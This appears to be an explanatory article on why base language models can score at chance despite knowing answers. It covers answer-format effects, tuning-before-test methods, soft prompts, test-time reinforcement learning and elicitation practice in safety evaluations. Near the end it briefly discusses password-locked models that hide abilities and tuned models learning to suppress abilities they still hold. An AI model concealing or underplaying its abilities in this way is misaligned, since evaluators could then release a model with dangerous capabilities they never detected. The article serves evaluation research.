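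Tuning might also have closed the gap by damaging the newer models. It did damage several of them at first, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, so the researchers switched to a lower learning rate, which makes smaller changes to the weights. As a further check, they gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and left the older ones as they were. The newer models' lead on MMLU changed only from −0.5 to 0.5 points, so damage is unlikely to explain the result.

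Equal tuning didn't remove every gap on harder tests. Newer models' lead disappeared on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but shrank by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and by 33% on the hardest MATH problems. The format may again be part of the reason, because most of the tuning questions had four options and the models had little practice with the later letters that MMLU-Pro uses. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant, though a lead of that size could still be real.

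### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The newest of the 56 models dates from June 2024. Since then, developers have become more open about preparing base models for tests. For example, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues as a reason to include instruction-like data late in pretraining, so that its models are familiar with the task they will be tested on.

In one experiment for Olmo 3, the developers continued training a model on 10 billion tokens. Replacing half of the web text with multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions raised the model's MMLU score from 55.6% to 58.8%, but lowered its average on a group of tests without lettered options from 53.4% to 52.5%. This suggests that the model improved at using the format more than it gained knowledge, although the questions also contained facts.

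In a larger experiment, adding instructions and worked reasoning to the mid-training mix raised average multiple-choice scores by 1.3 points on science subjects and 1.7 on others, much less than the 7-point lead from 2024. A recent base model has probably learned to choose answer letters before mid-training, and the mix without instructions may still have contained other questions and answers.

Even leaked test questions may not help if they are in the wrong format. The Olmo 3 developers found the whole of GSM8K in their mid-training data, yet the model did better after they removed it. They cite the developers of Marin, another open model, who saw the same thing and attributed it to the leaked questions being laid out differently from the test.

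Recent base models now seem to show larger distortions in written answers. *Olmo 3* scores base models on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, using both written answers and multiple-choice letters.

| Base model | Written answer | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 74.1 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.9 | 95.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 40.4 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.4 | 95.8 |

Gemma 3 27B scores 62 points lower than Olmo 3 on written answers but less than a point lower when answering by letter, so poor reading comprehension evidently isn't the cause. Model size doesn't explain the gap either, since the older Gemma 2 scored 71.5 on written answers with 9 billion parameters and 14.9 with 27 billion. Olmo 3's mid-training included 3 billion tokens of reading-comprehension questions, which had improved CoQA scores in a trial. That may account for part of its lead, but Llama 3.1 70B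 scored almost as high, and Meta hasn't published that model's training data.

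## Giving every model the same brief tuning before the test

A tester can give Qwen 1.5 and Pythia the same extra practice before the test. This can't undo the practice that only Qwen 1.5 had in pretraining, but with enough extra practice, that earlier difference should matter much less. The study of 56 base models used this kind of tuning to explain why newer models scored higher, and researchers have since turned it into a general way of testing models.

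In the formula for symbol binding, the aim is to bring b (how often binding works) close to 1 for every model without changing k (what the model knows). The main dispute about these methods is whether tuning leaves k unchanged.

### Tuning on the test's own training questions

Many tests come with a separate set of training questions. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tuned 61 models on such questions, separately for each of 24 tests. The models came from six families, included both base and tuned versions, and had at most 14 billion parameters.

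For each test, the researchers trained a model on up to 50,000 questions, with five passes through the set. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. This gave them 1,464 tuned models, which they tested without solved examples.

They call the resulting score a model's potential, as opposed to its performance as released. To see whether potential is more consistent across tests, they ranked the models on each test and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. The table shows the average agreement.

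| Rankings compared | As released, no examples | As released, five examples | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of tests | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open and each other test | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| ARC-Easy and each other test | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.52 means two tests rank 76% of model pairs in the same order, and 0.76 means 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. Adding solved examples to the prompt had a smaller effect, and Zhang and colleagues regard this as a weaker form of the same preparation.

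The rankings changed most on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions with short written answers. Before tuning, the largest GPT-2, a model from 2019, ranked about 36th, ahead of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 base model from 2024, which ranked about 40th. After tuning, GPT-2 ranked about 49th and Qwen2 about 10th. GPT-2 is very unlikely to have learned more facts than Qwen2, so the first ranking must have depended heavily on how the models wrote their answers.

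Tests can rank models consistently without ranking their knowledge accurately, though, if the scores mostly reflect model size. Size accounts for much of the agreement here. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tau rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two tests still ranked about 36% of pairs in opposite orders. Among those with 9 to 10 billion, it rose from 0.15 to 0.43. Zhang and colleagues expected lower agreement within a size group, because size is the main difference between the models. But someone choosing between two 7-billion-parameter models still can't rely on a single test.

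The choice of tests also limits the evidence. The researchers dropped five tests because more than a fifth of the models, most of them very small, didn't improve on them with tuning, which favours tests where the method works. They also dropped seven of the nine tests with written answers, including TriviaQA, partly because base models tend to keep writing until they reach the length limit. The two they kept were NQ-Open and GSM8K, a mathematics test, so the evidence on written factual answers comes only from NQ-Open.

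### Tuning checkpoints to use letters

Some tests have no suitable training questions, and a developer may want to test a model long before it can answer by letter. In *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025) address both problems by tuning each checkpoint on multiple-choice questions from a dataset other than the test's, then testing it by letter. They designed the method for models that can select the right answer text but not its label, like the early Olmo models on the colour task.

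Tuning improved the models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions on all but one of the test datasets. Cloze scoring also works early in training, but unlike this method, it doesn't show the model the answer options.

Bunn and colleagues argue that the tuned scores separate core knowledge from the emerging ability to follow a format. That seems right for a checkpoint that fully learns to use the answer letters, but an early checkpoint may need more tuning than a later one. If both are tuned on the same number of questions, the early one might still choose letters badly, and its score would understate its knowledge. Testing each checkpoint on the colour task after tuning would help detect this.

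The tuning also has to match how the tester reads the answer. *Amuro and Char* (2024) tuned checkpoints and then varied the layout of the test prompt. The tuned checkpoints did worst when the prompt contained only inputs and outputs, with neither the wording used in training nor an instruction.

A mismatch in how the tester scores the answer can lower a model's score far more. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to choose answers through a classification head, an added output layer that scores each option, and reached 90.8% on HellaSwag. The same tuned model scored 59.2% when the researchers ignored that layer and used cloze scoring. A larger model tuned to generate letters fell from 93.9% to 68.3% when they scored the probabilities of its candidate answers instead. Giving every model the same tuning therefore doesn't help if the test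 uses a different kind of answer.

### Ten trained vectors and a frozen model

The weights don't have to change at all. Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, leave the whole model frozen and train only a soft prompt. A model normally converts each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. In this method, the software puts ten extra vectors in front of those for the question:

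Z = [S; E(X)]

E(X) is the sequence of vectors for the question X, and S is the ten trained vectors. Training adjusts the numbers in S to make the expected answer more probable. The vectors in S don't have to correspond to any words, so they can take values that no written instruction could produce. For a model with 7 billion parameters, S contains about 42,000 numbers, or 0.0006% of the model's parameter count.

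Training runs for about 80 steps on roughly 640 examples from the test's training set and takes about a minute and a half for a 7-billion-parameter model. The tester then puts the same ten vectors before every test question.

In a blog post about the method, Erkan gives an example from GSM8K. Mimi picks up two dozen seashells, Kyle finds twice as many as Mimi, and Leigh takes a third of Kyle's. Mimi has 24, Kyle 48 and Leigh 16. For scoring, the answer should be in the form "#### 16".

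The base model correctly works out that Leigh has 16 shells, but it doesn't write the answer in the required form, "#### 16". It then repeats the question, gives 8 as the answer, explains why the answer is 16, and starts the question again. With the soft prompt, the model sets out the same three calculations, ends with "#### 16" and stops. The base model could already do the arithmetic and lost the point only because of the form of its answer.

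To check whether this holds more widely, Erkan and colleagues measured knowledge and format separately on seven models and seven datasets.

| Kind of test | Knowledge score | Format score |
|---|---|---|
| Listed options | The right option has the highest log-probability | The generated text exactly matches one of the options |
| Open answers | A second language model finds the right answer anywhere in the response | The second model judges that the response has the right form |

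During tuning, the knowledge scores stayed flat while the format scores rose to between 90% and 100%. Format scores levelled off after about 40 steps on tests with listed options, where the model only has to copy an option and its letter, and after about 80 on open questions. The researchers chose 80 steps because that was enough for the models to learn the format without a visible gain in knowledge.

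If a base model's score predicts how good its fully tuned version will be, a developer can compare many pretraining recipes without fully tuning every resulting model. Rankings of base models with soft prompts matched those of the fully tuned models more reliably than rankings with ordinary prompts, whether or not the ordinary prompts included three solved examples.

The comparison with ordinary prompts is weaker than it sounds because the rankings those prompts produced were easy to beat. According to Erkan, the base models' exact-match scores were near zero with those prompts, so the rankings were mostly noise, and the sorting program fell back on alphabetical order. Carefully designed few-shot prompts would have made a more demanding comparison, since they can raise scores well above zero, as the BOSE results for Llama and Gemma base models showed.

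### Practising on the test questions without their answers

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, use reinforcement learning instead of example answers. Their method needs only one question with a known answer and has two stages:

1. The model repeatedly answers the one labelled question, and training rewards the responses that reach the right answer. This teaches the basic form of the task.
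2. The model answers each test question 32 times. The most common answer counts as correct, whether or not it is, and training rewards the responses that match it.

The tester then scores the model on the test as usual. The second stage uses the test questions but not the answer key. To check whether models were just adapting to those questions, Wang and Heckel trained several models on 250 mathematics problems from MATH500 and tested them on another 250. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

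They developed the method partly because the results of ordinary tuning can depend on the training data. When they tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points. With their method, changing the one labelled question moved the score by less than a point. Rankings also became more consistent, with the correlation between GSM8K and MathQA rising from 0.58 to 0.91.

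The first stage can be essential. On a test of clinical diagnosis, a Qwen2.5 model trained without it learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25.0%. If every response gives the same diagnosis, the vote is unanimous and the model gets its full reward, even if that diagnosis is wrong.

With both stages, Gemma 3 1B's clinical score rose from 21.9%, which is below chance, to 42.3%. The score of MedGemma 4B, a medical model that was already instruction-tuned, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Wang and Heckel take this as evidence that the models already had much of the ability but weren't familiar with the task.

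The majority vote limits what the second stage can teach. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 40% of its responses and each of three wrong answers in 20%. Its average score on that question is 40%, but the vote selects the right answer, so training can raise the score towards 100%. If a wrong answer is the most common one, training pushes the score towards zero instead. The final result is therefore closer to how often the model's most common answer is right than to how often a single response is right. A fact that the model almost never produces will seldom win the vote.

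### Does the tuning teach what the test measures?

Suppose a base model scores 25% before tuning and 60% after it. It may have already known the answers, or it may have learned some of what the test is supposed to measure during tuning. Giving every model the same tuning doesn't show which explanation is right, because it only gives them the same opportunity to learn.

On a factual test, the practice questions can teach a model the answers if they cover the same facts. Using practice questions from another dataset, as Bunn and colleagues do, is a good control for this, provided that the two datasets don't overlap in the facts they cover. Train-before-test is more likely to have this problem, because its fifty thousand factual questions could well include some of the tested facts in different words, and five passes with LoRA give a model a fair chance to learn them.

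Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that their rankings reflect what the models had before tuning. They collected text from 2025, after all the models had been released, and measured how well each model predicted it before tuning, so tuning couldn't have affected the results. For base models, this ranking agreed closely with the rankings on the 24 tests after tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. But larger models tend both to predict text better and to learn more from tuning, so the agreement doesn't show how much of a given score came from facts the model already held.

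For soft prompts, the flat knowledge scores are more direct evidence. They make a large gain in factual knowledge unlikely, but a small gain could still be hidden on open questions. The second model gives credit if the right answer appears anywhere in the response, so a base model that produces several answers has several chances to be right. In the seashell example, the base model would get credit despite also answering 8. After tuning, the model gives one answer and stops, so it loses those extra chances. If it also learned a little, the two effects could cancel out and leave the score flat.

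Tuning can change a model's behavior substantially even when it trains few parameters. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) trained a soft prompt to make a frozen model imitate a teacher model that had already had reinforcement learning. For mathematics, the soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities, with 78% closed after 40 updates. It also made the model more likely to question or check a result after stating it. Written instructions to check its work closed at most 2.1% of the gap.

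A short soft prompt can thus change how a model works through a problem, as well as how it presents the answer. This seriously complicates tests of reasoning, which partly measure whether a model checks its work, but it matters less for simple facts. If nothing in the training examples supplies the answer to a question about Earth's core, the soft prompt's vectors can't contain it, so the answer must come from the frozen model.

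The same objection applies more strongly to reinforcement learning. Wang and Heckel compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. Those versions led by an average of 27 points in the reported scores, but most of that lead disappeared after Wang and Heckel applied their method to all the models. On MATH500, a Llama base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while a version with extra reasoning training fell from 50.0% to 46.3%.

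They conclude that the base models already had largely similar reasoning abilities and that much of the reported gain came from familiarity with the task. But other researchers had also used reinforcement learning to train several of the stronger versions, so using it on the base model may have taught that model the same skill. The check on the second half of MATH500 doesn't settle this, because a newly learned skill would carry over to new problems just as an existing one would. Most of the scores from before they applied their method also came from other researchers' papers, so the testing conditions may have differed.

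The results show that the base models could catch up with very little labelled data. But the method doesn't erase every difference, since versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept a consistent lead.

Together, the controls are fairly convincing for recall of facts when the tuning is short and uses different material from the test. They aren't sufficient for mathematics or clinical reasoning, where tuning can improve the skill being tested. Adding questions about invented facts, which no model could have learned, would be a useful further check. If tuning teaches only the format, scores on those questions should stay at chance.

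### What each method needs

The four methods suit different purposes.

| Method | What it trains | Data it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-before-test | Small additions to the weights | The test's own training questions | How good could this model become at the task? |
| Format tuning of checkpoints | The checkpoint | Multiple-choice questions from another dataset | How much does this checkpoint know, once it can use letters? |
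| Soft-prompt tuning | Ten input vectors | About 640 examples in the test's format | What can the existing weights do with a very good prompt? |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | The model's weights | One labelled question and the unlabelled test questions | How well could this model do with almost no labelled data? |

Every method requires access to the model's internals, or at least a service that lets the tester train it. That rules out many commercial models. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies and hope that such tests will encourage them to make tuning easier. They also recommend that new tests come with training questions, which many existing tests lack.

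Soft prompts take the least compute to train. Wang and Heckel timed the heavier methods using a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on GSM8K. Testing the model directly took 19 minutes. Their own method took about 6.6 times as long in total, and ordinary tuning on a large set of worked solutions took about 32 times as long, though a smaller training set would reduce that time. One limit of their method is that a majority vote works poorly for computer code, because two correct programs can look different.

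These scores don't measure how a model will behave as released. Someone who plans to use a chatbot without further training should care whether it gives answers in the right form, which an ordinary test measures. A measure of potential is more useful to a company choosing a base model to tune on its own data. LM-Harmony's *train-before-test*, the page of a public leaderboard that uses this protocol, compares the choice to one between a weaker student who crammed for an exam and a stronger one who arrived underprepared.

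### How developers might respond

Testing models this way could also change how developers prepare them. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model a leaderboard as a game. Each developer has a model of some underlying quality and can raise its score with extra training aimed at the test. The developer's payoff is:

U = R(rank) − c(e)

R is the reward for the model's rank, e is the amount of extra training, and c(e) is the cost of that training. The game has an equilibrium if there is a set of choices from which no developer could gain by changing only its own choice.

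When nobody is doing extra training, the developer of the second-best model will start if overtaking the best model costs less than the extra reward is worth. The developer of the better model can then retake first place by training its own. The second developer has now spent money for nothing and would do better to stop. But if it stops, the first developer no longer needs its extra training either, and the cycle can begin again.

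Chen and colleagues prove that the only possible equilibrium is one in which nobody does extra training. It exists only if, for every rank *r* below the top:

c(eᵣ) ≥ Rᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ

Here, eᵣ is the least extra training that the model at rank *r* needs to overtake the one above it. The condition is met when the effort of that training is at least as great as the benefit of moving up a rank. They argue that ordinary leaderboards generally don't meet this condition, especially when the models' scores are close.

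Tuning every model before the test makes the condition easier to meet. Each round of tuning usually raises a score by less than the one before, so a developer whose model has already had the common tuning needs much more training to gain another point. With enough common tuning, developers have no reason to add more, and the models rank in order of their underlying quality.

The researchers estimated the size of this effect with five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on WinoGrande. Without common tuning, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 steps of common tuning, a developer would need at least 384,668 extra steps to change it.

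The second number is extrapolated from curves that cover only the first 3,000 steps, less than a hundredth of the way there. The five models also differ greatly in size, which makes it harder for one to overtake another than it would be among close rivals at the top of a leaderboard. Rankings of similar-sized models were much less consistent in the train-before-test experiments, so a leaderboard might need far more shared tuning for closely matched models.

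The proof also assumes that a better model always scores higher after the same amount of practice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tuning may make it hard to distinguish a model's underlying ability from its capacity to adapt during the evaluation. A developer could build a model that learns unusually quickly from the tester's practice questions, and it would rise in the ranking without knowing any more facts.

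## Telling missing knowledge from a failure to answer

Tuning a model before the test takes computing time and access to its weights. A tester with one base model and a score near 25% can learn a lot from less demanding checks, each of which tests a different explanation for the score, starting with luck.

### The range of scores that guessing produces

If a model guesses on *n* questions and has probability *p* of being right on each, its score varies around *p* with a standard error of:

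√(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of scores from random guessing fall within 1.96 standard errors of the chance rate *p*. For 100 four-option questions, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or 0.043, so the range is 25% plus or minus 8.5 points. For the 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set, the standard error is 0.0037 and the range is 25% plus or minus 0.7 points.

| Four-option questions | Standard error | Range of 95% of guessed scores |
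|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 points | about 17% to 33% |
| 400 | 2.2 points | about 21% to 29% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 22.3% to 27.7% |
| 14,042 | 0.37 points | 24.3% to 25.7% |

A score inside the range is compatible with guessing, but also with some knowledge. A model that knows a share *s* of the answers and guesses the rest should score *s* + (1 − *s*)/4 on average. If it knows 10% of them, it should average 32.5%, which a model that only guesses could also score on 100 questions. On MMLU, a model that knows 1% of the answers should average 25.75%, right at the edge of the range for that benchmark.

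A model can also score above chance by luck. One that guesses on every MMLU question should score outside the 95% range for guessing on about three of the 57 subjects. Reporting the best score from several prompts has a similar effect. With five prompts whose errors are unrelated, a guesser's best score on 100 questions averages about 30%. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring the model on another.

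Missing knowledge can't explain a score far below the range expected from guessing. The usual cause is a scorer that rejects the model's replies, as with the tuned Phi-3 model that scored zero when it had to answer with a bare letter.

### Four checks on a chance score

Counting how often a model chose each letter requires no new runs. On 400 questions, a model guessing without a letter preference should choose each letter between about 83 and 117 times. If a model chose "A" 300 times, most of its answers evidently come from a preference for that letter. An even spread is less informative, because a model that knows the answers and one that guesses at random can both produce it.

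The tester shifts every option one letter along, with the text at D moving to A, and records whether the model chooses the same text again. A model that chooses by the text of the options does so every time, one that always outputs "A" never does, and one that picks letters at random does so 25% of the time.

The colour task, which puts the answer in the prompt, is a good control if it uses the same labels, layout and number of solved examples as the real test.

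The tester can test the model another way, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the answer texts, having it write its answer, or briefly tuning it on multiple-choice questions about other subjects.

The table gives invented results for three base models that all score 27% on 400 geology questions. The column headings give the diagnosis.

| Check | Can't use letters | Lacks the facts | Falls back on one letter |
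|---|---|---|---|
| Geology score by letter | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Answers that are "A" | 78% | 26% | 66% |
| Same text chosen after the shift | 12% | 74% | 24% |
| Colour task | 28% | 99% | 97% |
| Geology score by cloze | 55% | 28% | 46% |
| Geology score by letter after brief tuning | 56% | 28% | 50% |

The model that can't answer with option letters fails even when the prompt contains the answer, but it ranks the correct answer text first on more than half of the geology questions. Its score of 27% is therefore not evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

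The model that lacks the facts matches letters to options correctly. It usually chooses the same text after the options shift to different letters, but that text is right no more often than a guess. To find out why it chooses that text, the tester can show the options without the question. If the model still picks the same ones, it is probably choosing familiar or long phrases. If its choices change, it may have learned false information about geology.

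The model that defaults to one letter can use letters to choose options and has learned some geology, but on these harder questions its bias toward "A" often determines its answer. Averaging its choices over several orders of the options should recover part of that knowledge.

When a model scores at chance on every check, including the colour task, it can't take the test in any of these forms, and the tester has learned almost nothing about which facts it knows. The natural next step is to try stronger elicitation, such as a soft prompt.

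Even a diagnosis that the model lacks the facts is provisional, because a model can learn a fact in a form that a question can't retrieve, as the experiments with invented biographies showed. The safest conclusion is that none of the methods tried retrieved the facts.

### Separating the weights from the prompt

Testers who compare a base model with its tuned version usually give the two different prompts, so a difference in scores could come from the weights, the prompts or both. A crossed comparison separates these effects by giving both models the same prompt, then giving each the kind of prompt that suits it.

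Let S(w, p) be the score of weights *w* with prompt *p*. The difference between the tuned model in chat and the base model completing text is then the sum of two parts:

S(tuned, chat) − S(base, completion) = [S(tuned, completion) − S(base, completion)] + [S(tuned, chat) − S(tuned, completion)]

The first bracket changes only the weights, and the second changes only the prompt. For Gemma 3 27B's recall of areas, the first was −0.30 and the second was +0.01. The split can depend on which prompt is used to compare the two models, so a full comparison also includes the base model with the chat prompt.

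Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran most of this design on 41 models from five families. They tested whether language models track what a character believes, which is a different ability from recalling facts but raises the same problem with prompts. In one passage, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the model is scored correct if it assigns a higher probability to "garage" than to "fridge". In other versions David sees the move, so "fridge" is correct.

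Trott and colleagues deliberately gave all 41 models these same unfinished passages, but recognised that this could put the tuned models at a disadvantage. They therefore retested the 21 tuned models, using each model's chat template and asking where David thinks the wine is. They began the assistant's turn with "David thinks the wine is in the", so they could still compare the same two words at the same point in a sentence.

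The tuned models averaged 59.4% with the unfinished passages and 62% with the questions. The gain was statistically significant but small, and the best models didn't improve. The highest score from any tuned model was about 74%, with an unfinished passage, while people scored about 83%. The prompt therefore can't explain much of the gap between these models and people.

The effect of the tuned weights is harder to judge from the averages. All 41 models averaged 56.4% on the unfinished passages, which implies about 53% for the 20 base models, six points below the tuned ones. But the base group includes the Pythia models, which have no tuned versions in the study. When Trott and colleagues accounted for model size and the amount of training data, tuning had no significant effect on accuracy, while a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about eight points. Comparing each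 base model with its own tuned version would be a cleaner test. The study has no results for base models with the question prompt.

The formula for chance assumes independent questions, and for 192 two-option questions it gives a guessing range of about 43% to 57%. But the study's 192 passages are 16 versions each of only 12 stories, and a model that misreads one version may well misread the others, so the true range is probably wider. Trott and colleagues allowed for this by using a statistical model that treated the stories as a source of variation. They tested whether each language model's answers shifted with what the character had seen, and found that 14 of the 41 models were sensitive to the character's knowledge.

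### Whether findings about base models carry over

Chan and colleagues use the term "instruction-following confound" for the problem that a base model's output may not be an attempt to answer correctly. They also question what results from base models can show about tuned models.

Chan and colleagues argue that an error in a model trained to predict text may not persist after the model is trained to answer correctly. They compare the model to an image classifier trained to separate benign tumours from malignant ones. If that classifier is tested on predicting patients' gender and does worse on older patients, the result doesn't show that a classifier trained to predict gender would have the same weakness.

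A test of 13 base models supports this. One prompt states that if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner, adds that Ann had lunch, and ends with "Therefore,". The valid conclusion is that Sam made dinner. A second prompt instead adds that Sam made dinner, from which it doesn't follow that Ann had lunch. The test used 7,600 prompts of each form. Most of the models usually completed both forms with the name that hadn't been repeated, followed by the words that came after it earlier. This copying rule produces a valid conclusion in the first form but a fallacy in the second.

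The experiment is good evidence that a right answer from a base model can come from a pattern in the text. It doesn't show that tuned models stop using the pattern, because Chan and colleagues didn't test any. Trott's results suggest that some findings carry over from base to tuned models, since the two did about equally well when their size and training were similar. Failures to use answer letters often don't carry over, because tuning can remove them. Each finding therefore needs checking, ideally by giving the tuned version the same prompt.

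Solved examples could in principle control for the confound by making the task clear, but Chan and colleagues warn that a model may merely copy the examples' format or answer frequencies. They accept that base-model scores help track a model's development, but recommend that research on reasoning concentrate on tuned models. The case for avoiding base models is weaker for simple facts, because the colour task and a second scoring method can often show whether the model was attempting the question.

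### A low score as evidence of safety

Underestimating a model is a nuisance in most research, but in a safety evaluation it can lead a developer to release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody detected. Developers who deliberately keep a subject out of a model's training data also need a way to show that the model really doesn't know the subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with documents about certain potentially harmful biology topics removed. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge. The models had no formal instruction tuning, so a low score could have meant that they lacked the facts or that they had trouble with the format.

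O'Brien and colleagues first found that a model could beat chance on the test without knowing the answers. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other language models, shown only the options and no question, scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20. A score above 25% is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues mostly used the other 868 questions.

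The table compares the unfiltered model with the milder of their two filtered versions.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions, by letter | 52.8% | 41.2% |
| The 405 that models answered without the question | 73.3% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 33.9% |
| The same 868, after tuning on multiple-choice questions | 45.6% | 35.8% |
| 1,076 questions suited to cloze scoring | 36.3% | near chance |
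| MMLU | 45.7% | 44.7% |

Filtering might have removed multiple-choice questions along with the biology, leaving the filtered model less practised at the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues tuned both models on about 99,000 multiple-choice items, from which they had also filtered the biology topics. Both scores rose by about two points, and the gap stayed at nearly ten points. Equal tuning had closed the gap between older and newer models in the study of 56 base models, so the gap that remained here points to a real difference in knowledge. The nearly equal MMLU scores support this, since they show the filtered model could handle the letter format on other subjects.

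The researchers also wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant passage. This is a version of the colour task in the test's own subject. The filtered models did well when they had the passage, so they could understand the questions and answer in the required form but lacked the information.

Circuit breaking, a different safeguard, trains a finished model to disrupt its own internal processing of a chosen subject. Circuit-broken models also scored low on the biology questions, but they did poorly even when the passage contained the answer, so their low scores can't be taken as evidence of ignorance. Further training on ordinary text unrelated to biology quickly undid much of the safeguard but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, so the circuit-broken models had apparently still contained the biology facts.

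The filtered models also continued to score fairly low when O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered topics. This is a demanding test because such training can teach new facts as well as help a model recover old ones. A model that still scores low afterward probably had little stored knowledge to recover.

The filtered model still scored 33.9%, though, above the range of about 22% to 28% expected from guessing on 868 questions. It may have kept some facts, reasoned from general biology or used clues in the options that the researchers hadn't caught. Its near-chance cloze score is evidence that it lacks the knowledge, but weaker evidence than it seems, because even the unfiltered model scored only 36.3% in that format, which leaves little room for a difference.

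A model that lacks a fact may still be able to answer a question about it, because a model that can use a passage in its prompt could also use one that it finds with a search tool. The models tested were small and trained on relatively little text, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

### Whether evaluators should test base models too

Most tests of dangerous abilities use tuned models. *Run evals on base models too*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, began with an objection to this practice at Google DeepMind. Preference and reward training can teach a model to stop showing an ability without removing it. The opening post compares this to a chess program that is rewarded for putting up a good fight but punished for winning. Its rating would fall, although it would still need to know a lot about chess to lose convincingly. Testing the base model as well might reveal whether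 the tuned model lacks an ability or has learned not to show it.

One reply argued that this precaution is mostly misguided. Developers want their models to be good at programming and long tasks, so training generally strengthens those abilities. Tuned models may refuse or make little effort on harmful subjects, but base models do badly on long, open-ended tasks even with heavy prompting. Another participant recalled that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that the base version of GPT-4 did poorly in its tests, probably with around ten solved examples in the prompt. On this view, the better precaution is to test a "helpful-only" model, which a developer tunes to do every task as well as possible without training it to refuse.

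The original poster agreed that a helpful-only model would score higher, possibly much higher, but was uneasy about creating one. Another comment defended base models on different grounds. Most chess games in the training data appear in a standard written notation, so a model that learned chess in pretraining may play best by continuing a game in that notation. More generally, an ability from pretraining may be easiest to bring out in the form in which the model learned it.

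Both sides seem right about different tasks. On work that takes many steps, a base model can fail in too many ways before its knowledge matters, so a low score would give almost no reassurance. On short factual questions, the base model can do better, as Gemma 3's did at recalling areas. Factual tests cost little to run, so evaluators should test the base model, the helpful-only model and the released one. Where the main danger is underestimation, they should use the highest score, as long as they allow for the luck in picking the best of several.

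### What evaluators and developers do about elicitation

Guidelines from METR (2024) call for at least basic tuning to follow instructions before any test. Evaluators should then sort the remaining failures into what METR calls "spurious" and "real" ones. A failure is spurious if a small amount of training or a simple correction would remove it on almost any task, as with refusals or trouble with simple formatting. Evaluators should correct these failures or count the attempt as a success. Missing expertise is a real failure, which they should try to reduce on practice tasks but leave in the final score.

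"Tradeoffs" fall between these, where a fix that helps on one kind of task hurts on another. For instance, a model that checks every step carefully may run out of tokens before it finishes.

By this scheme, a base model that knows the answer but can't give its letter has a spurious failure. This failure may be difficult to spot, because wrong letters look the same whether the model lacked the facts or couldn't use the labels. METR expects an attentive person with no special expertise to recognise spurious failures by reading what the model wrote, but reading alone won't reveal this one. Evaluators can find it by moving the options and running the colour task.

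METR also asks evaluators to describe the cause of each failed run, and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Low scores on fairly easy tasks should make them suspect that they elicited the model's abilities poorly. METR based these guidelines on experience and describes them as informed guesses that it hasn't confirmed by experiment.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes its procedure in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and report both positive and negative results. The protocol cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The institute also uses elicitation to represent different kinds of misuse, since people differ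 in prompting skill and computing power.

Evaluators can test their methods on a model known to have a hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) did this with models trained to show an ability only when given a password. If a method fails to bring out an ability the model is known to have, its failure on another model is weak evidence that the ability is missing there. The paper also notes many cases in which people brought out new abilities in existing models, sometimes long after release.

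The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires its signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared what eight developers had reported about their elicitation methods. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described techniques such as tools, repeated attempts and longer reasoning. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned". These five may have used elicitation without reporting it, but an outsider can't judge a low score without that information.

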